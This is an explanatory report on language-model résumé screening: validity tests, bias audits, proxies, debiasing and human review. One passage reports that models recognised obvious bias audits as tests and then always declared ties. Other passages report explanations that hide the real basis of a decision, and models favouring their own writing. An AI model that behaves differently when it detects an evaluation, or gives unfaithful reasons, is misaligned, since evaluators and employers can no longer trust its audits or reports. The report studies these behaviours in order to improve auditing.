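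For each applicant, the record should include the list of qualifications, the exact instructions, the model version, the cut-off, the résumé text the model received, the model's output and the name of anyone who granted an exception. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether an applicant passed because of payroll experience or because the owner waived that requirement.

The model's explanation can't replace this record, because it can be least reliable in the cases where a reviewer most needs to notice a problem. Roy and colleagues compared the model's reasons before and after 2,191 attempts to change a decision. In all 93 cases where the attempt succeeded, the new reasons had a fault, such as marking a missing qualification as met. When the decision stayed the same, only 8 of 2,098 explanations acquired a fault.

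### Two tests of validity

Researchers often judge hiring software by how well it agrees with human ratings or past hiring decisions, which may themselves be wrong. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, instead built pairs of résumés for which the right answer was known. If R(a) is the set of job-relevant qualifications that candidate a has, a valid screen should follow two rules:

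- If R(a) contains everything in R(b) and at least one thing more, choose a.
- If R(a) and R(b) are the same, decline to choose.

Criterion validity is the share of unequal pairs in which the model chooses the better candidate. Discriminant validity is the share of equal pairs in which it declines to choose. Both tests are needed because a model that always declined would score 0% on the first and 100% on the second.

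The rules don't cover the choice between a bookkeeper with payroll but no stock experience and one with stock but no payroll experience. Real shortlists include many such choices, so passing both tests is a minimum standard.

Castleman and colleagues collected 186 job descriptions, mostly from technology companies. For each, they had a model write a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications. They then removed one, two or three of these qualifications, or added one, two or three preferred ones. Nine models compared the résumés in random order and could decline to choose. Each range in the table runs from the result on résumés written by Claude to the result on those written by Gemini. The last column gives the share of each model's errors in which it declined to choose instead of picking the weaker candidate.

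| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart | Errors that were refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% | 93% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 93–97% | 96–99% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 90–96% | 95–99% | 84% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 84–93% | 91–95% | 94% |
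| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% | 94% |

The better models rarely chose the weaker candidate. Claude Sonnet 4 failed on about 10% of pairs in which the candidates differed by one qualification. If 93% of those failures were refusals, it picked the weaker candidate in less than 1% of these pairs.

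A model's refusal to choose does little harm if a person then looks at both résumés, but a screen that has to name eight people can't allow refusals. When the candidates differed by one qualification, GPT-4o mini chose correctly about 55% of the time and declined to choose about 42% of the time. If it had picked at random in those cases, it would have passed over the better candidate in about 24% of the pairs.

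Some of the refusals look reasonable. In one pair, the only difference was a sentence about "technical curiosity and passion", and six of the nine models declined to choose. In another, one candidate had a computer science degree and the other listed no education, but the job accepted equivalent practical experience. Seven of eight models declined, and a recruiter might have done the same.

The models did worse on real résumés. Castleman and colleagues edited anonymised résumés from a Reddit forum to create the same kinds of difference. For software jobs, criterion validity fell by an average of 9 percentage points, and wrongful refusals rose by 10. Claude Sonnet 4's validity fell only from 97% to 92%, while Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 72% to 43%. The researchers used just ten résumés for each job, so the size of the drop is uncertain. All nine models are more than a year old, and since the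 larger and newer ones generally did better, current models would probably score higher.

### Choosing between equals

For the second test, Castleman and colleagues reworded a résumé without changing its qualifications, then gave the two versions names or awards that suggested different races or genders. For software jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to choose in 99% of these pairs, GPT-5 in 98% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 95%. Gemma 3 12B had picked the better candidate 96% of the time for software jobs when there was one, but it declined to choose in only 37% of the equal pairs. When models did choose, they sometimes gave false reasons, such as "better formatting" when the two résumés were formatted much the same.

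When an award or membership stated the candidate's race and gender, models wrongly picked white men over an equally qualified candidate in 14% of pairs, and members of the other three groups in 22% to 25%. When the name was the only clue, the rates were 10% to 12% for all four groups.

Castleman and colleagues also made the models choose between paired candidates, which is closer to how many employers use them. A model that treated the groups equally would choose each group in about half of its pairs. White men had the lowest selection rates overall, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. The gaps shrank or reversed for a German-speaking sales job.

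The pattern by race is less certain in tests where models could decline to choose a candidate. For nursing jobs, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the Black candidate in 37% of pairs and the white candidate in 14%. The paper reports the opposite pattern for software jobs, but its race figures for those jobs are identical to its gender figures, which suggests a copying error.

### The same qualifications in different words

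Applicants with equal qualifications can present them very differently. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) created 102 fictional candidates for 17 occupations and wrote five versions of each résumé: the original, a wordier version, one in paragraphs, one with AI-polished prose, and one with the kind of damage that occurs when software extracts text from a file. Language models scored each résumé separately, and the researchers compared the scores in pairs.

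Changing the presentation altered 29% to 46% of the results, depending on the model. The most accurate model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored the stronger candidate higher in 78% of pairs, but 30% of its results changed with the presentation. These models are small and old. A fifth of the pairs also compared equally strong candidates, where the slightest change in score counts as a different result. For one model, damaging the layout changed more results than any other change in presentation. An employer can reduce that risk by checking the text its software extracts from a few résumés before running the screen.

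Models also prefer writing by models, especially their own. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common and had several models write new summaries for them. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. After the researchers adjusted for measurable differences in writing quality, GPT-4o would pick its own summary about 91 times in 100, a gap of 82 percentage points over the human one. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates whose summary came from the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted.

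Xu and colleagues tested two remedies. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text reduced GPT-4o's gap from 82 points to 61, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 79 to 30. Taking a majority vote with two much smaller models reduced the gap to 30 for GPT-4o and 23 for Llama 3.3 70B. The vote may make the screen less accurate, because one of the small models, Llama 3.2 3B, scored the stronger candidate higher in only 55% of pairs in Chen and Xiao's test.

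Models also tend to agree on which other models write the best letters, but this shared preference shrinks when they see the candidate's CV as well. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine models score them from 1 to 10. When the scoring model saw only the letter, the most favoured writer gained 0.45 points on average. When it also saw the CV, the largest average gain was 0.12 points. The models' preference for their own letters stood out more with the CV included. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above its average for the same candidates, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no preference for its own.

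Pagan and colleagues then gave the 25 stronger candidates for each job letters from one model and the 25 weaker candidates letters from another. In the worst combination, the stronger candidates used a free model that runs on a laptop, and about two of the 25 lost their places because the two groups used different models. About two more would have lost their places even if everyone had used the same model. For a borderline applicant, luck in the scoring therefore matters about as much as the worst choice of model.

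Much of both preferences came from measurable features of style, most strongly similarity to the job advert. Letters that were easier to read also scored higher. A screen that checks qualifications one by one might be less influenced by these features, but these studies did not test that.

### What happens after hiring

People are inconsistent screeners too. Roy and colleagues asked 15 experts to compare résumés that differed by one qualification, with the difference highlighted. Only 79.6% of their 186 judgments matched the intended order. In Castleman and colleagues' test, GPT-5 got 83% to 90% of such pairs right without highlighting. The two tests used different résumés, so the figures do not prove that GPT-5 is better. Some of the experts' disagreement with the answer key may also be due to flaws in the key.

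The best evidence on later job performance comes from an older kind of software. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) studied a company that trained a program on the results of its past interviews for software engineers. In a field experiment, the program overrode the company's human screeners in randomly chosen cases. Candidates picked only by the program were 14% more likely to pass a blind interview and get an offer than candidates picked by both. They were 18% more likely to accept an offer, and once hired they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. Many of the candidates picked only by the program had no elite degree, referral or previous experience.

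This result may not apply to a chatbot given a job advert, because Cowgill's program had learned from the company's own interviews. It had also benefited from the screeners' inconsistency, because they occasionally let through unusual candidates whose interview results provided evidence that such people could succeed.

Field studies of language models have mostly tested interviews. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) compared recruiters who saw a résumé and a report on an AI-led interview with recruiters who saw the résumé without the report. Of the candidates shortlisted with the report, 46% passed the final human interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. The difference is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 34 percentage points. Two of the researchers are affiliated with micro1, which supplied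 the interview software.

In a second experiment from the same study, about 21% of the candidates who completed the AI interview had listed a required skill but showed no knowledge of it. This limits what any résumé screen can achieve, because even a model that read their résumés perfectly would have passed them on that skill.

Passing an interview is also different from doing the job well, and Aka and colleagues had no data on performance after hiring. A review, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), describes an experiment by Jabarian and Henkel in which either an AI or a person interviewed applicants, and human recruiters made the decisions. Across 53,660 applications, AI interviews led to more offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention. Among hires with performance records, performance did not differ significantly between the two groups. *A Brave New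 World of Hiring*, a Monash University working paper, reports that AI assessments of interviews predicted applicants' later employment success substantially better than human recruiters did.

No published study seems to have followed applicants from a language model's résumé screen into the job to see how they performed. Of 18 companies that sold automated pre-employment assessments, only one had published validation studies, according to an investigation cited by Castleman and colleagues.

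An employer can gather some evidence itself by interviewing a few randomly chosen rejected applicants along with the shortlist, without telling the interviewer which ones were rejected. The furniture maker might add five of the 82 rejected applicants to the eight on the shortlist. If eight of the 82 were as good as the people on the shortlist, the five would include at least one of them only about 41% of the time. Finding nobody good in one round is therefore weak evidence that the screen works, and the owner would need to repeat the exercise over several hires.

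## Testing a résumé screen for bias

A résumé screen can pick out good bookkeepers and still turn away more women than men, or prefer one name to another on the same résumé. Employers have two main ways to check for this, and a screen can pass one and fail the other. They can compare how often the screen selects real applicants from different groups, or test it on pairs of invented applicants who differ in one trait.

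### Comparing selection rates

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the screen passes 80 of the men and 60 of the women. The selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the screen passes, is 40% for men and 30% for women. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives a ratio of 0.75. The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, flags any ratio under 0.80, so it flags this screen. It would not have done so if the screen had passed four more women, because 64 out of 200 is 32%, and 32 / 40 is 0.80.

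The ratio does not reflect how many people applied. If the screen passes 8 of 20 men and 6 of 20 women, the ratio is again 0.75, but the difference is two people. A screen that treated both groups alike would produce a gap of at least ten percentage points more than half the time with 20 applicants in each group, and about 4% of the time with 200. Small employers can therefore learn very little from selection rates. If half of the furniture maker's ninety applicants were women and the shortlist had five men and three women, the ratio would be 0.60, but replacing one of those men with a woman would make it 1.00.

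Selection rates also reflect differences between the applicants. If more of the men had run payroll, a screen that looked only for payroll experience would pass more men. The employer would then know that the requirement excludes women at a higher rate, but not whether the model also treats women worse.

### Counting the pairs that split

A paired audit submits two applications that are identical except for one trait, such as the name, and compares the decisions. In most pairs, the screen passes both versions or rejects both, so these pairs give no sign of a preference. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the pairs in which the decisions differ. If b is the number of pairs that favour one group and c the number that favour the other, the statistic is

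χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c).

A screen with no preference would split these pairs about evenly, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on a large scale. The oldest model they tested, GPT-3.5-turbo, judged 24,024 pairs of applicants, each pairing a name common among white Americans with one common among Black Americans. It passed only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The gap in selection rates is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, and the statistic is 509² / 1,396, or about 186. If the model had no preference, it would have passed only the white-named applicant in about 698 of the 1,396 split pairs, give or take 19, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

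The same result easily passes the four-fifths rule. GPT-3.5-turbo passed about 91% of all applicants, which works out to roughly 92.1% of those with white names and 89.9% of those with Black names, a ratio of 0.98. The four-fifths rule flags only large gaps, but with 24,024 pairs a statistical test can show that even a small gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

A high pass rate also makes the ratio of pass rates look better. GPT-3.5-turbo rejected about 10.1% of the Black-named applicants and 7.9% of the white-named ones, so a Black name raised the chance of rejection by about a quarter. In a 2004 field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, employers called back about 9.7% of white-named applicants and 6.5% of Black-named ones. That gap was about one percentage point wider than GPT-3.5-turbo's, but the ratio of callback rates was 0.67. An employer whose screen passes nearly everyone should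 therefore compare rejection rates too.

### Fourteen models and the same résumés

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models from eight developers on 6,006 real entry-level job postings in the United States. They made four pairs of applicants for each posting, matching each pair on education, work history, age and gender. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a phone interview. The gender test covered 13 of the models and used 48,048 pairs of men and women.

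The table gives each gap in percentage points and the group it favoured. An asterisk marks a result that is no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

| Model | Released | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | March 2023 | 2.12, white | 1.92, men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | None clear | 5.80, women |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 0.61, Black | 1.85, women |
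| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 3.01, Black | 0.84, women |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | None clear | 0.53, women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 0.37, Black* | None clear |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | None clear | 0.68, women |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 1.04, Black | 2.12, women |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0.70, Black | 0.41, women |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 0.40, Black* | Not reported |
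| Qwen3.5 397B | February 2026 | 1.04, Black | 0.63, women |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | None clear | None clear |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | 0.67, Black | 0.18, women* |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 1.60, Black | 0.67, women |

(The paper misdates three releases, giving May 2023 for GPT-3.5-turbo, November 2024 for Llama 3.3 70B and October 2024 for Claude Haiku 4.5.)

Only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names or men. Every later model favoured Black names or women, or showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first pushed the models past neutral and then back towards it, which fits the results for OpenAI's three small models in the table. They did not test this explanation, and the evidence for the earlier bias comes from a single model.

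Most of the gaps are small, but Claude 3 Haiku's gap in favor of women falls below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. The model passed only about 25% of applicants, roughly 28% of the women and 22% of the men, for a ratio of about 0.79. A discrimination claim by men would in principle be as valid as one by women, because American law protects both.

The design leaves out much of what happens in a real screen. Names were the only signal of race, the models could answer only yes or no, and the researchers turned off reasoning in models that normally reason before answering. They used one set of instructions and mostly small, cheap models. GPT-oss-120b also passed 13% of applicants in the race test but 45% in the gender test, an unexplained difference because the profiles should have been similar.

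### Why audits reach different answers

Studies from 2024 mostly found the opposite pattern by race. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) cites two that found a clear preference for white-associated profiles over Black-associated ones. Keita and colleagues report that in one of these, by Wilson and Caliskan, three models favoured female names in only 11.1% of cases. Other early studies variously found a preference for white over Hispanic applicants, higher scores for women and lower scores for Black men, and bias against men. The findings vary so much that reading only one of these papers could be misleading.

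The results differ partly because the studies tested different kinds of model. Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models, which turn a résumé and a job advert into lists of numbers and measure how similar they are, while Gao and colleagues tested chat models, which answer questions. The direction of bias can change within a year or so even among chat models from one developer, as happened with GPT-3.5-turbo.

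The measured bias also depends on the prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first gave models a simple hiring task with an instruction not to discriminate, and found almost no gap between demographic groups. They then added an employer's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash selected Black candidates for interviews 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates. Meta's page contained language about diversity, but removing that language made little difference. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but telling the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back.

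The same model can favor a group on one task and disadvantage it on another. Gerszberg and colleagues found that older models were 14% more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, yet most of them offered the women less pay. The form of the question can also create a gap between groups. When *Beyond the Name* (2026) forced models to choose between two equivalent résumés, the selection-rate ratio for some ethnic groups was 0.39, which would be a serious failure on a bias test. The models were mostly picking whichever résumé came first, and the gap disappeared once they were allowed to declare a tie.

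Researchers also signal race and gender in different ways. Some change only the name on a résumé, while others add pronouns, clubs, languages or adjectives, which may carry information relevant to the job. Keita and colleagues used all of these in a matched-résumé study published in November 2026. The models' salary estimates favoured men, but the researchers did not ask the models whom to interview, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that newer models favour women at that stage.

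The same study found smaller differences in the jobs that models recommended. The first job on the list was managerial 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for the male versions. The lists for men and women had few job titles in common, but a small check with GPT-4o-mini suggests that this does not reflect strong stereotyping. In that check, two lists for the same résumé overlapped by 0.517 on a scale from 0 to 1, and lists for the male and female versions overlapped by 0.527, so most of the variation was ordinary randomness.

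Differences by race varied across models, but Asian versions of the résumé tended to get the highest salary estimates, and white and Native American versions the lowest. When Keita and colleagues asked models to identify each candidate's group, the models correctly identified only 8% of the white versions and 48% of the Native American ones, mostly because they answered that the group was unclear. The salary ranking may therefore partly reflect how clearly each version signaled the candidate's group.

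*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, by giving them the same applications under different names and asking for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking. None of the 36 planned comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage showed a clear difference by race. In hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The advantage of being listed first was about as large as any difference by race that the study measured.

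Vohra and Ravikiran also asked the models what each request was for. When four identical applications appeared together under different names, the models described the request as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, and they always declared a tie. They did so just as reliably when the applications differed only in a hobby. Such an obvious audit is therefore uninformative, so the researchers based their ranking results on candidates of varying quality, which the models rarely identified as a test.

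Recent models generally seem to have little bias for or against a name by itself when they make a simple pass-or-fail decision. The bias that remains depends on the details of the task, so an employer can't learn from a published audit how its own screen behaves.

### Age, disability and combined traits

There is much less evidence on traits other than race and gender. This gap matters because a 2023 review of field experiments, cited by Keita and colleagues, found that human employers discriminate against older and disabled applicants at least as severely as against ethnic minorities.

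*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) reports the largest experiment on age. In June 2024, GPT-4o mini wrote 34,560 résumés for named applicants in 54 occupations. On average, it made the women 1.6 years younger than the men and gave them about 11 months less experience. It then scored these and other generated résumés from 1 to 100. Older men received the highest scores, although young women scored higher than young men. Men gained 0.04 points more than women for each year of age, or less than one point over 20 years. The older applicants' résumés could also differ in experience, so this was not a paired test of age.

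*BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models whether organisations benefit more from hiring younger or older workers, and nine leaned towards older ones. A model's opinion about workers in general is weak evidence of how it would treat a 60-year-old's résumé.

Two studies found signs of disability bias in language models. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) gave models candidates with the same qualifications but different answers to the disability question on many application forms. The models preferred candidates who said they had no disability, even over those who declined to answer. In an earlier study described by Keita and colleagues, GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when disability-related awards were added. Employers can avoid the first problem by withholding answers to the disability question from the model, but awards are harder to withhold because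 they are part of the résumé.

Tests of one trait at a time can miss bias against a combination of traits. Suppose 100 applicants from each of four groups apply, and the screen passes 50 white women, 50 Black men, 30 white men and 30 Black women. The selection rate is 40% for men, for women, for white applicants and for Black applicants, so the ratios for sex and race are both 1.00. But only 30% of Black women pass, compared with 50% of white women, a ratio of 0.60. Employers should also calculate rates for combined groups, although these groups are smaller and the results less certain.

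### Proxies, and why deleting names is not enough

A proxy is a detail that reveals a protected trait without naming it. A graduation year shows an applicant's approximate age, and a gap in employment is more common among people who have cared for children or been ill. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes an Amazon recruiting tool that learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's", as in the name of a women's club.

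Tan and colleagues measured how well language models could infer a candidate's ethnicity and gender from a résumé with the name removed. They wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with one of four ethnic groups and one of two genders. The models identified ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.93 to 1.00 and gender with scores of 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. They could infer ethnicity from the languages listed and gender from the hobbies and activities. Gemini 3 Flash's ethnicity score rose from 0.13 with no added details to nearly 1 when only languages were added.

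The 18 models also generally favoured Chinese and white men and ranked Malay and Indian women lowest. In direct comparisons with the original résumé, the win rates of the best- and worst-treated groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose strongly stereotyped details, so the gaps on ordinary résumés may be smaller. Some details, such as membership of a robotics club, could also be relevant to a job, but the ranking of the groups was similar in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations.

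A college can also signal a candidate's race. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college alumni network to résumés without names. Some résumés listed Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, and others listed Georgetown or Emory. The open models they tested favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse.

An employer can't delete every proxy from a résumé, because some also describe qualifications. A bookkeeper's work dates, for example, show both experience and approximate age. *PopResume* (2026) separates the part of a difference between groups that arises through education and work experience from the part that arises through details such as name and address. An employer can similarly ask what each résumé item adds once the applicant's qualifications are accounted for. A graduation year usually adds nothing if the work history is included, so the software can remove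 the year.

A paired audit that changes only names will miss bias that works through a proxy. Suppose 30% of the women who apply and 10% of the men have a gap in employment. The screen rejects everyone with a gap and passes 40% of the others, whatever their sex. Changing a man's name to a woman's would never change the decision. Yet the selection rate would be 28% for women and 36% for men, and the ratio of 0.78 would fail the four-fifths rule. The employer can find the cause by testing pairs of résumés that differ only in the gap.

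### What reduces bias and what only seems to

An instruction not to discriminate is easy to add, but Karvonen and Marks found it unreliable once the prompt resembled a real employer's. In one small model, Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 percentage points to 11 with the instructions against bias still in place.

Telling the model to act as a fair-minded expert is no more dependable. Keita and colleagues compared prompts that cast the model as an ordinary recruiter with prompts that cast it as a senior recruiter trained in fairness. Of 15 combinations of model and instruction, the senior role clearly narrowed the salary gap between men and women in seven and widened it in two. The two roles also differed in experience and working methods, so something other than the fairness training may have caused the improvements.

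Asking a model for reasons can increase bias. In Tan and colleagues' direct comparisons, it raised the average difference between the best- and worst-treated groups from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points, though some models improved. Gerszberg and colleagues found that it also made models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone. Reviewers also cannot rely on the reasons to reveal bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and found no mention of either in its written reasoning.

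Their own remedy changes the model's internal calculations. As a model reads a résumé, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. Karvonen and Marks compared the average lists for Black and white candidates, and for men and women, to find the direction in which they differed. If v is the list for a piece of text, u is that direction (with length 1) and m is the midpoint between the two groups, the edited list is

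v′ = v − (v·u − m)u.

The product v·u measures how far the text lies along the direction. If one group averages 3 and the other 7, the edit moves every résumé to the midpoint, 5. The model then has much less information about the trait, including what it inferred from the applicant's college. In the tests, the edit reduced gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points, and usually to less than 1, but it lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. The edit requires access to the model's internals, so only the developers could make it for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The study covered only two races and two genders.

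In the first example, lowering the cut-off for women until 80 of them passed would give both groups a selection rate of 40%. But it would be disparate treatment of men, and a man who lost his place because of it could sue. Separately, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination, has since 1991 prohibited employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It seems unsettled whether a model's résumé score counts as such a test.

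Throwing out the results is also risky. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven discarded a firefighter promotion exam because few Black candidates had scored high enough. The Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against those who had done well, because it lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The Court said employers could still consider fairness when designing a test. It is therefore safer to find the problem before real applicants arrive and change the screen for everyone, for instance by dropping a requirement the job doesn't need.

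### A test plan for an employer

The employer should test the screen as it will run, with the same model version, instructions, company description and cut-off. The best test material is past résumés for the same kind of job, with personal details replaced. The employer should use many names for each group, since a handful could have associations unrelated to the group, and should test important proxies for group membership separately.

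The number of pairs needed depends on the smallest gap the employer wants to find (g) and the share of pairs the screen decides differently (d). For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap with the usual 5% threshold, the number is approximately

n = 7.85 × d / g².

GPT-3.5-turbo made different decisions on the two résumés in about 6% of pairs. At that rate, finding a gap of 5 percentage points takes about 190 pairs, a gap of 2 points about 1,200, and a gap of 1 point about 4,700. An employer can estimate the rate for its own screen with a trial run of a few hundred pairs. The pairs should come from many résumés, because even a thousand name changes on the same ten résumés give little evidence of how the screen treats others.

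An employer testing with real applicants needs about 350 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a difference between selection rates of 40% and 30%. The furniture maker will never have that many, but testing 1,200 pairs of résumés takes only 2,400 short requests to a model. If the owner can't run the test, the vendor may be able to supply results for the same model and a similar job.

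Two extra checks help show whether the audit works. The employer can submit the same résumé twice to measure how often the screen's result changes at random. It can also add a known bias to a copy of the results, such as turning 3% of one group's passes into rejections, and see whether the analysis detects it. Vohra and Ravikiran used planted differences this way. They also discovered that a large apparent gap between Black and white names came from their own mistake of giving the two groups different applications.

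An employer that tests ten traits and proxies at the 5% threshold has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰) if the tests are independent and the screen is unbiased. A threshold of 0.5% for each test cuts that chance to about 5% but requires about 70% more résumé pairs. The employer should also decide in advance how large a gap would stop the screen from going live, because a gap can be statistically significant but too small to matter, or large enough to matter but not statistically significant.

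A single audit goes out of date because developers change and retire their models. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested models that decided whether to invest in start-ups, and repeated the test a year later. By then, developers had retired two of the original four models, and another was no longer available through the same service. The fourth had kept its name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had fallen to about four-fifths of its earlier size. Developers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that all five model updates it examined changed how severely the models graded essays, though not always in the same direction. Neither study involved résumés, but a screen with a fixed cut-off would be vulnerable to both kinds of change.

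A fixed annual audit is therefore too slow on its own. This schedule would suit an employer that hires regularly:

| When | What to test | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Before first use | Names and the main proxies, in pairs | About 1,200 pairs for each |
| After a change to the model, instructions or cut-off | The same pairs again | The full set |
| Every month | Saved résumés, to catch unannounced changes | About 200 |
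| Every quarter | Selection rates of real applicants, including combined groups | Everyone who applied |
| Every year | New résumés and names, in pairs | About 1,200 pairs for each |

The quarterly check depends on applicants volunteering their race and sex, and the employer has to store the answers where the screen can't read them. In the monthly check, the employer compares the new decisions with the old ones. If more decisions have changed than in the earlier test with identical résumés, the full audit is due, even if the vendor has announced nothing.

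If the vendor allows it, the employer should stay on a named model version and test the replacement before switching. If the vendor retires the old version before testing is finished, a recruiter can read the résumés until it is.

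## How much human review catches

Human review improves a model's output only if the reviewer finds the mistakes and leaves correct work alone. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they reject no applicant without human review. In experiments, review has helped a good deal in some settings and hardly at all in others.

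### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time, the source documents, the competence to disagree with the model and the authority to act when they disagree. Workplaces often don't provide all of these. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, report that attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County spend about four minutes reviewing each debt case. The average file has 55 pages, so an attorney who read all of it would have about four seconds per page.

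Source documents help reviewers only if they read them. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters. One recruiter puts AI summaries of job interviews into candidates' files for the hiring manager, and said that people very rarely look at the full transcripts, although they are available.

Competence is harder to assess, because a reviewer who does well alone may do badly after seeing a wrong answer. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of which came with a deliberately incorrect AI suggestion. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

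Reviewers who can overrule a model may not do so when it takes extra effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested annotations. They corrected fewer of the mistakes when a correction took extra effort. A recruiter who can approve a model's recommendation with one click, but must justify every override in writing, has the same incentive to leave mistakes uncorrected.

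Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates two forms: following incorrect advice and missing problems that the machine did not flag. The clinics' paralegal would make the second mistake by assuming that a contract has no missing clauses because the model listed none.

### Following a biased shortlist

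In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct a biased résumé screen. They analysed the choices of 528 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. Each participant completed four tasks, with four minutes in each to shortlist three of five male candidates. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified and served as an attention check.

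The first task had no recommendations. In the other three, participants saw recommendations that appeared to come from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. One set was neutral, one was moderately biased (at rates taken from tests of three real models) and one recommended candidates of only one race.

A valid shortlist had to contain three of the four qualified candidates, so one race was always in the majority. The table shows how often that majority was white for high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner.

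| Recommendations | White majority recommended | White majority chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely favour white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favour other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely favour other candidates | 0% | 9% |

People showed little bias on their own, matched the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the severe bias only slightly. The pattern was similar for low-status jobs, such as housekeeper.

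Participants who called the recommendations unimportant seem to have resisted only the kind of bias they recognised. Their choices barely changed when severe bias matched a familiar stereotype, such as favouring white candidates for high-status jobs, but shifted by 49% on average when it went against the stereotype.

Taking an implicit association test before choosing candidates may have reduced the effect. The test is a timed sorting exercise that measures how readily people link racial groups with high or low status. Participants who took it first chose candidates who did not fit the stereotype about 13% more often. The evidence is weak, because none of the direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. Test scores also did not predict participants' choices, so any benefit probably came from the reminder about stereotypes.

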